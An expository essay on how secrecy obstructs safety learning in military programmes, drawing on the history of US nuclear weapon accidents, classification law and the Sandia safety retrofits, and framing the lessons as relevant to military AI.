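# How secrecy affects safety learning in military AI development

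## Secrecy rules and learning from failure

Armed forces develop much of their technology in secret, and the secrecy rules also determine who learns of its failures. An engineer may need to know about a fault in another unit's equipment but have no permission to read the report. Nuclear weapons programmes offer the longest record of this problem. Over decades of secrecy, they had accidents and near misses (events that caused little or no harm but could have caused much more). Governments later released enough documents for historians to trace which lessons reached the people who needed them. Military artificial intelligence has the same problem, because armed forces now run AI models on closed networks, where a model's developer, its other users and outside researchers may never learn of a failure.

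Safety learning is the process of noticing a failure, reporting it, explaining it, sharing the explanation and acting on it so that the failure does not recur. Secrecy can interrupt this process at any step. Cost, rivalry and haste can too, and the historical cases are hard to interpret largely because these causes are hard to tell apart.

### Classification, clearances and compartments

Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance, which a government grants after a background investigation. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information*, a history from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that a government must sometimes control information that gives it a significant advantage over adversaries, or would give adversaries one if lost. US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage they expect from its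 disclosure. In *Transforming the Security Classification System*, the Public Interest Declassification Board described that estimate as "more art than science" and observed that agencies often make it in isolation from one another.

Under the need-to-know rule, people with a security clearance see only the information at their level that their own task requires. Compartmentalization applies the same idea across whole organisations, with managers dividing a programme into groups and denying each group the others' information. Quist notes that a scientist may be unable to discuss a problem fully with an equally cleared colleague in another group of the same organisation. This makes safety work harder because the person most likely to recognise a fault is often someone who has seen it elsewhere.

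Quist traces compartmentalization to the civilian scientists and administrators of the National Defense Research Committee, who adopted it in 1940 to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Popular accounts instead credit General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The committee's secretary later judged that such rigid compartmentalization had been unnecessary, but thought it had probably made the services more willing to share their own secrets.

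After the Army took over the bomb project in 1942, Groves let people have information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. By the end of the war the project employed 485 security staff, according to Relyea, in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*. Besides guarding against spies, Groves wanted to keep the laboratory leaders focused on their own work. He testified in 1954 that they would have been "frittering from one thing to another" if he had told them about the whole project.

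The physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that these divisions had slowed American work on the bomb. He said American scientists should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for bombs. British scientists, who worked without compartments, reached that conclusion by mid-1941 and passed it on. Szilard could only guess how much time was lost, and he had a grievance against the rules. He also described scientists deliberately breaking the rules to tell the project's leaders about a Navy method of enriching uranium. The project did not adopt that method until 1944, but Groves had known about the Navy's pilot plant since December 1942, so ignorance among the leaders cannot explain the whole delay.

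Secrecy also worked as its defenders intended. In 1940 American physicists withheld a paper showing that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently had its scientists seen the American result. Secrecy helped here by leaving an enemy's mistake uncorrected, but a programme wants its own mistakes to be corrected.

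### How wartime practice became law

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the postwar law, introduced in December 1945, would have restricted only technical information related to nuclear science, leaving the basic science free. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. In early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. The version that became law on 1 August 1946 transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission but kept most of the Army's controls on information.

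The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power, except data that the Atomic Energy Commission judged it could publish without harming national defence. Contractors could not give anyone access to Restricted Data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty", although people with wartime access could keep it during the investigation. Anyone who disclosed the data with intent to injure the United States risked the death penalty. The same section directed the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" on which scientific progress depends.

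Restricted Data is "born classified," meaning that it is secret from its creation until an official acts to release it, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should. Quist points out that a private citizen could in principle create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. An account of a weapon fault that contains design details is therefore classified from the start, and its safety lesson stays secret until someone with authority extracts it.

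Congress relaxed the test for release in 1954, mainly so that industry could build power reactors, but the basic scheme survived. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the nuclear law as a precedent for classifying AI research that could help malicious actors. They expect constitutional protection of speech to be the main obstacle, since courts let the government block publication in advance only under very narrow conditions.

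### Reasons for keeping a failure quiet

Keeping secrets from enemies protects information they could use, such as a way to disable a weapon. This secrecy harms safety as a side effect, and officials can weigh that harm against how much the secrecy delays the enemy.

Organisations sometimes use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, shielding themselves from critics, courts or budget committees. The Atomic Energy Commission suppressed documents about physicians who had injected terminally ill patients with plutonium to study its effects, according to the *Los Angeles Review of Books* review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*. A related but milder motive is the wish to work undisturbed. General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled telling the Secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that another Manhattan Project would need a level of secrecy possible only in wartime, "to avoid interference"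 with its commander.

An overseer who is refused information has little way to tell whether the refusal reflects a real worry about leaks, a contest for power, or both. In 1951 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, wanted to know how many nuclear weapons the United States had, of what kinds and where. They had a legal right to ask, but George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, had refused an earlier request on grounds of national security. The reviewer of Wellerstein's book reads the episode as a contest for power on both sides as well as a real worry about leaks.

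Some confidentiality helps safety learning by encouraging candour. A pilot or technician who expects punishment has a good reason to say nothing, so an investigator may promise to keep their testimony private, as the US military does under a rule called safety privilege. The investigator can still share the lessons without releasing the testimony. A reform that removed this protection along with other secrecy rules would probably make safety worse, because investigators would learn less from witnesses.

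### Where secrecy interrupts learning

ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from a European association of safety specialists, divides learning into reporting, analysis, planning corrections, carrying them out and monitoring the results. According to the guidance, learning fails unless people complete every step. For secret programmes, it helps to combine planning and carrying out corrections into one step, action, and to add separate steps for noticing problems and passing on information, because need-to-know rules directly affect both.

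To notice a failure, people must know what normal operation looks like and what could go wrong. An operator who has learned a procedure but not the reason for it may mistake a warning sign for a quirk of the equipment.

Someone who sees a safety problem needs a lawful way to report it. If the only person with authority over the problem works in another compartment, the witness must either stay silent or breach security. Szilard's colleagues breached security, but they were senior scientists in wartime, and a junior technician would have had far more to lose.

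Explaining a failure takes expertise, and classification reduces the number of experts who can examine it. Quist suggests that inadequate peer review may be one of the most expensive consequences of secrecy in science. A classified report may reach only a few readers, none of whom knows enough to review it rigorously, so errors survive that open publication would have exposed. Quist is writing about research in general and offers this as informed opinion more than measurement, but it probably applies to accident investigations too, since they are a form of research done under worse conditions.

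The need-to-know rule most directly obstructs passing a lesson on, because it restricts information to people who need it for a task they already have. Someone who has never heard of a hazard cannot show that they need to know about it. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, mentions a document that lists at least 1,200 US nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety design, did not receive many of the military's accident reports.

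Even when a fault is well understood, someone with money and authority has to fix it. Quist lists wrong decisions among the harms of classification, made when officials lack relevant facts because they have no clearance or because nobody thinks they need to know. Secrecy also removes outside pressure, since legislators and journalists who have never heard of a fault cannot ask why it is still there. But secrecy is easiest to blame wrongly at this stage, because officials who know all about a defect may still leave it alone if the repair is expensive or would take weapons out of service.

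### Why organisations learn poorly from near misses

Two schools of thought disagree about how much any organisation can learn. One, normal accident theory, comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that small failures in complex systems interact in ways no designer foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly sets off the next, the safeguards may not stop the cascade. On this view, serious accidents in such systems are rare but unavoidable.

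High reliability theory studies organisations that have few accidents despite dangerous work, such as the crews of aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019), by the philosopher Daniel Little, reports that the theory's proponents attribute this record to leaders who put safety first, backup channels, authority for the people closest to the problem, a strong safety culture and constant training. They also expect organisations to learn from accidents and near misses. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason argued that where bad events are rare, people who see nothing presume that nothing is happening. He thought the best remedy was a system that collects, analyses and spreads reports of incidents and near misses.

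In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high reliability theory and normal accident theory against the history of the American nuclear arsenal. Robertson's review of the book lists the main cases as the Cuban missile crisis, the early warning system, the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland, and the alert of 1973, which Sagan used to check whether the military had learned from the earlier events. Sagan found a long series of near misses and concluded that normal accident theory fitted the record better, even though the arsenal had discipline, money and strong reasons for care, which should have favored high reliability theory.

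Sagan attributes organisations' failure to learn to ambiguity, blame and secrecy. A near miss seldom has one obvious cause. When a crew catches a false alarm in time, its commanders can conclude that the system nearly failed or that it worked, and the second conclusion is more comfortable. The people who know most about an incident are often those whose careers it threatens, so they report it late, partially or not at all, while their superiors prefer to blame an operator rather than the design or the command. Secrecy adds to these problems because units inside an organisation, and organisations that share a hazard, keep their incidents from one another.

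In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan bases the argument on general organisation theory. Members of large organisations look for information where their training and past experience lead them, and their units compete with one another and pursue their own interests. Declassifying everything would change none of this. On this account, secrecy worsens a failure to learn that would exist without it.

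Sagan's evidence does not clearly settle the dispute. The United States never suffered an accidental nuclear explosion, and a believer in high reliability can read the same near misses as proof that the layers of protection held. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan gives the armed forces some credit. He wrote that they did worse than the public knew, but better than anyone should have expected given the demands on them, and that the problems reflected "the inherent limits of organizational safety" and not incompetence. According to Princeton University Press, the book's publisher, the evidence came from formerly classified archives, so for decades no outsider could have used it to test the competing claims.

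*Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) links the schools by proposing that an organisation can become highly reliable over time, even if it did not begin that way, by encouraging people to report more incidents and working through what they report. The proposal is theoretical, but it implies that a secret programme would need a flow of reports of small incidents to someone who can compare them.

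### An illustration: the value of a pooled record

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a fault appears on average once in 20,000 uses of a system, and that ten compartments each use the system 3,000 times. Suppose also that engineers investigate an odd event only when they see it a second time.

The expected number of sightings, λ, is the number of uses divided by 20,000. That gives 0.15 for one compartment and 1.5 for all ten together. For rare, independent events, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k sightings:

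P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The chance of at least one sighting is therefore 1 − e^(−λ), and the chance of two or more is 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). For a single compartment, the chance of two or more sightings is 0.0102, or about 1%. The chance that at least one of ten separate compartments has two or more sightings is 1 − (1 − 0.0102)^10, or about 10%.

| Who holds the records | At least one sighting | Two or more sightings in one record |
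|---|---|---|
| One compartment, 3,000 uses | 14% | 1% |
| Ten separate compartments, chance that any of them qualifies | 78% | 10% |
| One pooled record, 30,000 uses | 78% | 44% |

The chance that somebody sees the fault is 78% with or without pooling, but pooling raises the chance that somebody recognises a repeat from 10% to 44%. In about a third of cases, then, the fault turns up at least twice across the programme, but without pooling every witness believes it happened only once.

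The calculation assumes that each use carries the same small, independent risk, that staff notice and record every occurrence, and that they describe it in terms another group would recognise. Real faults often cluster. If a bad batch of parts went to a single compartment, its staff would see the repeats themselves and pooling would add little. Incomplete reporting is a more serious problem. If staff report only half of the occurrences, the chance that the pooled record contains two or more drops from 44% to 17%, though this is still better than the chance for ten separate compartments with perfect reporting. A pooled record also creates a security risk, because a single spy could copy every known weakness from one place.

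## Nuclear weapon accidents that designers did not hear about

The American armed forces kept a pooled record of their nuclear weapon accidents. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, a joint military body, compiled reports from the armed services, civilian organisations and contractors in *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), a 225-page document covering July 1957 to March 1967. The agency planned to add new reports every quarter, and wrote the document for "commanders and personnel who have nuclear weapons responsibilities". Robert Peurifoy and William Stevens, who led much of the weapon safety work at Sandia, had never seen it until the journalist Eric Schlosser showed it to them decades later, according to Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). Schlosser had obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act while researching his 2013 book, *Command and Control*.

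### Designers and handlers

Laboratories working for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission designed the weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designed most of the electrical system around them, including batteries, timers and safety switches. The armed services stored, loaded and flew the finished weapons.

In the early years this division posed little danger of an accidental nuclear explosion, because the Commission kept the fissile cores separate from the weapons and crews would insert them only when preparing for war. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how designers in the mid-1950s began sealing the core inside the explosive during manufacture and adopted batteries that could lie inert for years and then deliver full power almost at once. A weapon in storage now contained everything it needed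 to explode. Its safety depended on a few devices that kept electricity away from the detonators, and therefore on what happened to those devices in service.

The Air Force started keeping loaded bombers on the ground ready for immediate take-off. Schlosser says in Nextgov's *Q&A*, a September 2013 interview, that nobody consulted the weapons' designers and that they did not know weapons were leaving their bunkers for these ground alerts. A bomb on a taxiing aircraft is much more likely to be exposed to burning fuel, a collision or a fault in the aircraft's wiring than a bomb in a bunker. The units handling the weapons did not always know about safety problems that the laboratories had found.

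Air Force leaders believed the weapons were safe and, after a while, no longer told Sandia's engineers about every accident. Wellerstein (2014), in *Accidents and the bomb*, thinks this distance between the weapons' users and designers explains why official accounts of the same accident so often conflict. He compares the situation to the "certainty trough" proposed by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Committed users of a technology are more confident in it than its builders, who know its weaknesses, or outsiders, who distrust it, because users see the finished results without the doubts behind them. Here the Air Force was the committed user, and it also decided which accidents the engineers needed to hear about.

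The two sides did have some contact. Soon after the Air Force set up safety study groups in 1957, Sandia began sending a representative, who was often the only technically trained person in the room. Stevens also blames the laboratories, writing that weapon designers took about six years after 1961 to fully appreciate the threat from severe accidents, partly because nobody at Sandia or the other laboratories had the job of "weapon design conscience". Schedule pressure also mattered. In 1954, when an engineer was having trouble with a safety switch for the project that produced the Mark 39 bomb, Sandia's vice president for development made clear that he would rather accept some loss of safety than a delay. The engineers solved the problem in time, but better reporting from air bases would not have changed the vice president's priorities.

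### Incidents that seemed too minor to pass on

According to Nextgov, the Pentagon considered hundreds of nuclear weapon incidents between 1957 and 1967 too minor to report to Sandia's safety officials. In one, a fighter accidentally released a Genie anti-aircraft missile, which fell onto a weapon trailer. An aircraft carrier's elevator crushed a Boar missile. Corrosion set off explosive bolts on a Jupiter missile and blew off its warhead, and the retrorockets of a Thor missile suddenly fired at a launch site in Britain. A short circuit left smoke pouring from a Nike missile's warhead.

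Schlosser estimates that the military's document lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents, many of them trivial. Some of the less dramatic entries would have been the most useful to a designer. In one, a crew was lowering a training version of the Mark 6 bomb, which contained no explosive, from a bomber with the arming plugs in place and the arming wires still attached to the aircraft. The wires pulled out, as they would in a real drop, and the bomb ran through its normal firing sequence until current burned the fine wires that set off the detonators. The Defense Atomic Support Agency added that different sources had reported very similar accidents, with the same result, on three occasions.

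In another entry, a technician testing the warhead section of a Nike-Hercules missile plugged a cable into the wrong socket, and investigators later found that one bank of the batteries had fired. Elsewhere, a trolley carrying a live Mark 6 broke away from its truck because of a weak coupling, and the agency counted five similar incidents. A mistake that a single base would blame on a careless crew looks more like a design problem when four crews have made it.

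The evidence that Sandia missed these reports is limited and rests largely on what Peurifoy and Stevens told Schlosser. The military's list drew on civilian organisations and contractors, so other people at Sandia may well have contributed to it or read it. Sandia also commissioned the study behind the figure of at least 1,200 weapons, according to Nextgov. That study counted weapons in accidents and incidents it classed as "significant", from 1950 up to March 1968. By 1970, when the study was dated, somebody at Sandia had evidently gained access to many accident records. Most likely, reports reached the laboratory late and incompletely, and did not reach some of the people best able to use them.

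### Why the official list has only 32 accidents

The explosion of a Titan II missile in its Arkansas silo in 1980 prompted the Department of Defense to prepare a public list of nuclear weapon accidents, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The list has 32 entries from 1950 to 1980. The department wrote that the list was complete to the best of its knowledge, but that reporting requirements had varied among the services, particularly in the earlier years.

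The official list counts 32 events, whereas Sandia's study counted 1,200 weapons, and one event can involve several weapons. The two counts also cover different periods, so dividing one by the other doesn't measure how much the Pentagon concealed.

Most of the gap comes from the definition of an accident. In the Navy's categories from 1978, reprinted by the Center for Defense Information, a "Broken Arrow" is the most serious accident short of one that risks war. It includes the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon, radioactive contamination, theft, loss, and hazards to the public. "Bent Spear" covers other significant incidents, and "Dull Sword" covers the rest. These categories depend mainly on the harm done, so an incident in which a weapon nearly arms itself but isn't damaged may fall into a lower category than one in which a crew drops a weapon without its core into the sea.

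Schlosser told Drollette that 16 of the 32 listed accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the bombs were incomplete or contained no nuclear material. But a lightning strike on a Jupiter missile would not have qualified for the list. According to the official list, the Army never had an event serious enough to include, although the smoking Nike warhead was on an Army missile.

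Definitions probably do not explain every omission. In January 1961 a pilot at Lakenheath, an American air base in England, started the engines of an F-100D fighter and accidentally released its fuel tanks. The fuel caught fire and flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft, but firefighters put them out before the bomb's explosives detonated. The American and British governments denied the accident. The military's secret list contains an entry that closely matches it, though without a date or place. According to that entry, the fire melted the bomb's side panels and damaged some of its detonators. This damage seems to meet the Navy's later definition of a Broken Arrow, but the Lakenheath accident is not among the 32. Schlosser thinks accidents abroad were easier to hide.

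How an incident was classified could also determine whether anyone investigated it. In 1962 a crew at an overseas base unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an aircraft and found their safety switches in the armed position. The Pentagon did not consider this an accident, so it had no obligation to send a response team. Paul Souder, an engineer in Stevens's division at Sandia, spent seven months tracing the cause. A loose nut in one of the aircraft's junction boxes had connected an obsolete heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the cockpit control. Stevens supported the work under his division's responsibility for aircraft controls, not weapon safety.

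### What Sandia did learn, and the record of no detonations

Sandia's specialists did help investigate major accidents, and Stevens writes that they earned an almost automatic invitation from the Air Force. One such accident involved a Minuteman missile in South Dakota in December 1964. Somebody checking the electronics repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse, which set off a retrorocket and sent the warhead falling about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. Laboratory staff arrived the next day. The Air Force had asked for their help but was ready to move the warhead without it, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. An official from Livermore advised waiting for people who knew the design, and the engineers then made sure that static electricity from the crane could not reach the warhead. Sandia's report recommended that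 the laboratories respond to future trouble whether or not anyone asked them to.

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, even a partial one, as Reese noted in a 1986 compilation for the Defense Nuclear Agency. Schlosser calls this an incredible record for a country that built almost 70,000 weapons. He credits the engineers and military discipline, but also luck.

That record cannot show that the weapons were as safe as their designers intended. If n independent trials produce no detonation, the highest probability p still compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level satisfies

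(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n.

With 1,200 weapons in significant incidents, p is about 1 in 400. Stevens describes a standard for sealed weapons of one detonation in a million exposures. A clean record is therefore compatible both with weapons that met the standard and with weapons that missed it by a factor of more than a thousand. The calculation is rough, because the incidents ranged from dents to crashes and many of the early weapons had no core inside. It still explains why engineers could not learn enough from counting explosions and needed details of how each near miss unfolded.

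### The Goldsboro crash

The best-documented near miss occurred over Goldsboro, North Carolina, shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961. A B-52 bomber on airborne alert was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons. Its right wing began to leak fuel, losing 37,000 pounds in about two minutes. The pilot lost control while testing the aircraft's handling before landing, and the bomber broke up in the air. Five of the eight people aboard survived.

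A team including a Sandia engineer reached the nearby air base that night. Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) states that the disintegrating aircraft pulled the arming rods out of both bombs, as happens in a deliberate drop. One bomb's parachute opened, and that bomb landed almost intact. The other fell freely and buried itself in the ground.

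| Stage | Bomb whose parachute opened | Bomb that fell freely |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Completed its cycle | Stopped by the impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | Showed "arm", but its contacts had never moved to that position |

In the bomb with the open parachute, a switch that senses air pressure had also closed. The bomb's arming sequence ran normally until it reached the arm/safe switch, which only the cockpit controls were supposed to move. That switch was still set to "safe", so the sequence stopped and the unit that fires the detonators never charged. The other bomb fell freely and hit the ground before its timer could finish. The indicator on its arm/safe switch caused some alarm, but an examination indicated that the impact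 had broken the switch internally and turned the indicator.

The 1961 report concluded that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's weapon safety department, reviewed the accident eight years later and wrote that one switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". The investigators in 1961 were satisfied that the switch had worked. Jones agreed that it had, but he was worried that so much had depended on it.

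Some authors say the bomb originally had four safeguards and others say six, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The 1961 report also lists a high-voltage safety switch that was still at "safe", but it credits the arm/safe switch with preventing the detonation.

Calling the Goldsboro bomb "one switch from detonation" describes its condition but not its odds of exploding, because nobody can say how likely a suitable short circuit was as the bomber broke up. Some writers reject the idea that the bomb was so close to exploding. A blog quoted in the online discussion *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961* points out that two crew members had to apply a specific voltage and current, for a specific time, before the switch would turn. The system was supposed to work that way, but in the 1962 incident a loose nut armed four bombs with no action by the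 crew, and the National Security Archive reported in 2014 that the type of switch involved at Goldsboro had failed on other occasions.

Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to such a crash, and the kit was available, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the accident, the Air Force withdrew bombs of this type from alert until the work was complete. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that units installed safety modifications on time. The responsible people knew about this weakness and had a remedy, so missing accident reports cannot explain the delay.

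The public learned the facts much more slowly:

- **1961:** Newspapers reported the crash that same evening, including the presence of two nuclear weapons and an assurance that they were safe. The local papers dropped the story after the second day.
- **1981:** The official accident list described the crash, the parachute and a missing piece containing uranium, but said nothing about the arming sequence.
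- **By 2003:** The historian Chuck Hansen, who died that year, had reported that three of four arming devices operated. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* also says, wrongly, that the bombs had no nuclear capsule, when in fact their nuclear material was sealed inside.
- **2013:** Schlosser obtained and published Jones's review, as *B-52 Crash Nearly Caused Nuclear Explosion Over North Carolina* (2013) reported.
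- **2021:** The government released a much fuller text of Sandia's original report, sixty years after the crash.

Sandia's engineers had the essential facts within weeks, so secrecy did little to stop them from understanding the accident. It mostly protected the programme from outside pressure. Schlosser argues that safety improvements usually follow accidents, especially ones the public knows about. In the Fowler letter of 1974, Sandia was still pressing for repairs to other weapons.

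### A safety history with fewer readers

Stevens retired from Sandia in 1985 and later wrote a history of its work on weapon safety, security and control, partly to explain earlier engineers' choices to people then in the field. Schlosser considers it the best and most thorough history of the subject. Stevens planned to circulate it throughout the nuclear weapons community as "Official Use Only", a restriction below classified. Reviewers decided it was too detailed for that, so he prepared a shorter version for wider distribution and left the full one classified. The Department of Energy then raised the classification of the shorter version as well, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive requested it in 2014 and published a censored copy in 2022.

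A 1997 guide from the department classified any detail beyond what the official accident list contained. In the chapter on Goldsboro, Stevens therefore copied the official paragraph and explained that he could not discuss what engineers had found when they examined the bombs. Readers with the right clearance and a need to know could still consult the full version, but a young engineer browsing for background would have found only an outline of the accident, without the technical explanation.

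There was a reasonable argument for withholding some of this material. A 1958 Air Force safety study warned that someone who knew a warhead's circuits could detonate it with a little equipment and time. In 1961 Stevens himself objected that military manuals and training courses revealed too much about how the circuits worked. A history of weapons that left service long ago seems less dangerous. The Archive doubts that all the deleted passages are sensitive, because the shorter version was originally much less restricted. Schlosser's requests for records of weapons that no longer exist convinced him that officials were often protecting their agencies from embarrassment.

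## Known weapon flaws and the outside review of 1990

In the early 1970s, engineers at Sandia found that a fire could make the electrical systems of nuclear weapons behave unpredictably. They had not seen many of the military's accident reports, but their own tests revealed the flaw. They designed a remedy and told the officials responsible. Even so, the W69 warhead on the Short-Range Attack Missile, one of the weapons that worried them most, stayed on alert aboard bombers until June 1990. Those officials knew about the flaw, so ignorance on their part cannot explain the delay. If secrecy contributed, it did so mainly by keeping Congress and the public out of the debate.

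### Fire, crushing and stray current

Weapon engineers call accident conditions an abnormal environment. A weapon must stay in working order in a normal environment, such as a storage bunker or a routine flight. In an abnormal environment, such as a burning or crashing aircraft, it need not work afterwards, but it must not explode. A Sandia report, *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments*, gives four pounds of TNT as the usual threshold for an unacceptable nuclear yield.

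Until 1968, a typical safety requirement limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million. Stevens recalls that it did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, worried about the per-weapon reading. With about 10,000 weapons, the chance of a detonation somewhere would be roughly 1 in 100, which no official could have defended politically.

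Walske issued new standards in March 1968. In normal environments, a warhead could have at most a one in a billion chance of detonating prematurely over its lifetime, which reduces the chance of a premature detonation among 10,000 weapons to 1 in 100,000. In abnormal environments, the limit was one in a million for each accident. Walske wrote that he expected no increase in development time or cost. The standards covered future weapons and left open what to do about the thousands already in service.

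Stevens took charge of a new safety department at Sandia that year. His staff wanted to know whether they could calculate the risk for a realistic circuit. Using classified drawings would have required their contractor to follow security procedures, so they drew up the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, with switches similar to those in early weapons. Trial runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer suggested that a full analysis would have to consider an impractical number of failure paths.

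Sandia's engineers also heated the plastics that insulate and encase weapon circuits. At high temperatures these plastics char and begin to conduct electricity. By early 1972 the engineers had concluded that, within a certain range of temperature and heating time, they should expect short circuits in every type of encased circuit board they had tested. They therefore could not rely on a wiring diagram to predict what a burning weapon would do.

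One of the damaged boards came from the W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. The military had received only about five of these warheads and had not yet deployed them. Sandia's managers immediately urged the government to stop production and recall the warheads, and engineers added fuses to prevent the dangerous currents.

### Strong links and weak links

Stevens's staff could not predict everything a damaged circuit might do, so they looked for a design in which a few predictable parts would keep the weapon safe. They had the basic idea by mid-1969 and briefed the Pentagon on it in late 1970.

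The design starts with an exclusion region, where barriers keep electricity away from the components that fire the detonators. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links, which are built to stay open in an accident. One closes only when it receives a coded signal from the operator. The other closes only when it senses the motion of a real flight, such as its trajectory or spin. Older switches responded to a simple 28-volt current, so a stray current from an aircraft's wiring could operate them.

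Enough heat or crushing will make even a strong link fail. Engineers therefore add a weak link, a component such as a capacitor that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently under milder conditions than the strong links do. They place it in the same part of the weapon as the two strong links so that all three are exposed to the same heat. In a fire, the weak link should fail first and leave the weapon unable to detonate.

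Analyses and tests gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an outside panel. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million,

which is Walske's limit for an accident. The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose, for illustration, that one accident in 100,000 had some effect that defeated both links at once. The total chance would rise to about 11 in a million. The weak link protects against the most obvious causes of such a joint failure, extreme heat and crushing.

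The complete system entered service in 1977 with the B61-5 bomb. By the start of 1990, about 52% of American nuclear weapons had it.

### The Fowler letter

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and spent his first months working out what the new findings meant for existing weapons. He concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft needed attention first, and proposed fitting the new safety system to four older types of bomb. Sandia's top managers heard the proposal in February 1974. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, successfully argued against it. They said that a retrofit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

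In April, Peurifoy and his superior, Vice President Glenn Fowler, took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who directed military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission. Graves and his staff listened but offered no support, so Fowler put the warning on the record in a letter dated 15 November 1974. He pointed out that the requirements for most aircraft-delivered weapons had assumed long storage in bunkers and brief periods of transport. By then, however, crews kept many of these weapons on alert aircraft. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* contains the same passage about storage and transport.

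Fowler proposed a ten-year programme to retire or retrofit seven types of weapon and to replace four types with new models. In the meantime, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risks, and he wanted the Commission to recommend limiting alert duty to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

Donald Cotter, a former Sandia manager who now chaired the Military Liaison Committee, visited the laboratory with Graves. Stan Spray, who led the design safety work under Stevens, showed them weapon parts that had been burned or crushed in tests and real accidents. The exhibit became known as the burned-board briefing, after its charred circuit boards. Stevens heard that both visitors were so angry that their comments "defied reason".

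The letter had some effect. Cotter's executive secretary soon acted to require insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by fire or impact, in the only new nuclear weapon then in development. In May 1975 the Pentagon approved a joint safety study of the entire stockpile. Stevens considered the study's technical work excellent, but he thought officials were mostly using the demand for detailed studies to put off a decision.

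By mid-1985, Sandia's staff had given the briefing about 245 times, and about 800 people from outside the laboratory had attended, including generals and several of the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. By 1990, the total audience had reached about 5,000.

### The W69 on bomber alert

The Air Force carried the Short-Range Attack Missile, or SRAM-A, on bombers that it kept ready for take-off. The missile's W69 warhead lacked the strong-link system. A fire could break out while a crew was starting the engines in a readiness drill, or another aircraft could crash into a bomber waiting near the runway. Either accident might scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion.

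In September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Senator William Cohen later quoted a witness who had told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that the result could have been worse than the Chernobyl disaster if the wind had blown the other way.

A presidential task group had reviewed the nuclear weapons programme in 1985. It was distressed that the government had not begun modifying weapons until 1984, even though engineers had identified ways to improve their safety by 1973. Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council at the group's suggestion. The council brought together senior officials from the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, which was by then responsible for the weapons laboratories.

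In February 1988 Peurifoy asked Troy Wade, the acting head of the Department of Energy's weapons programmes, to arrange for the Council to visit Sandia, but Wade did not reply. The following month Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the problem with the department's under secretary, who agreed that it was serious and said that both cabinet secretaries should already know about it. He named Wade as the person to deal with it. Wade then exchanged letters that Stevens calls evasive with Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy.

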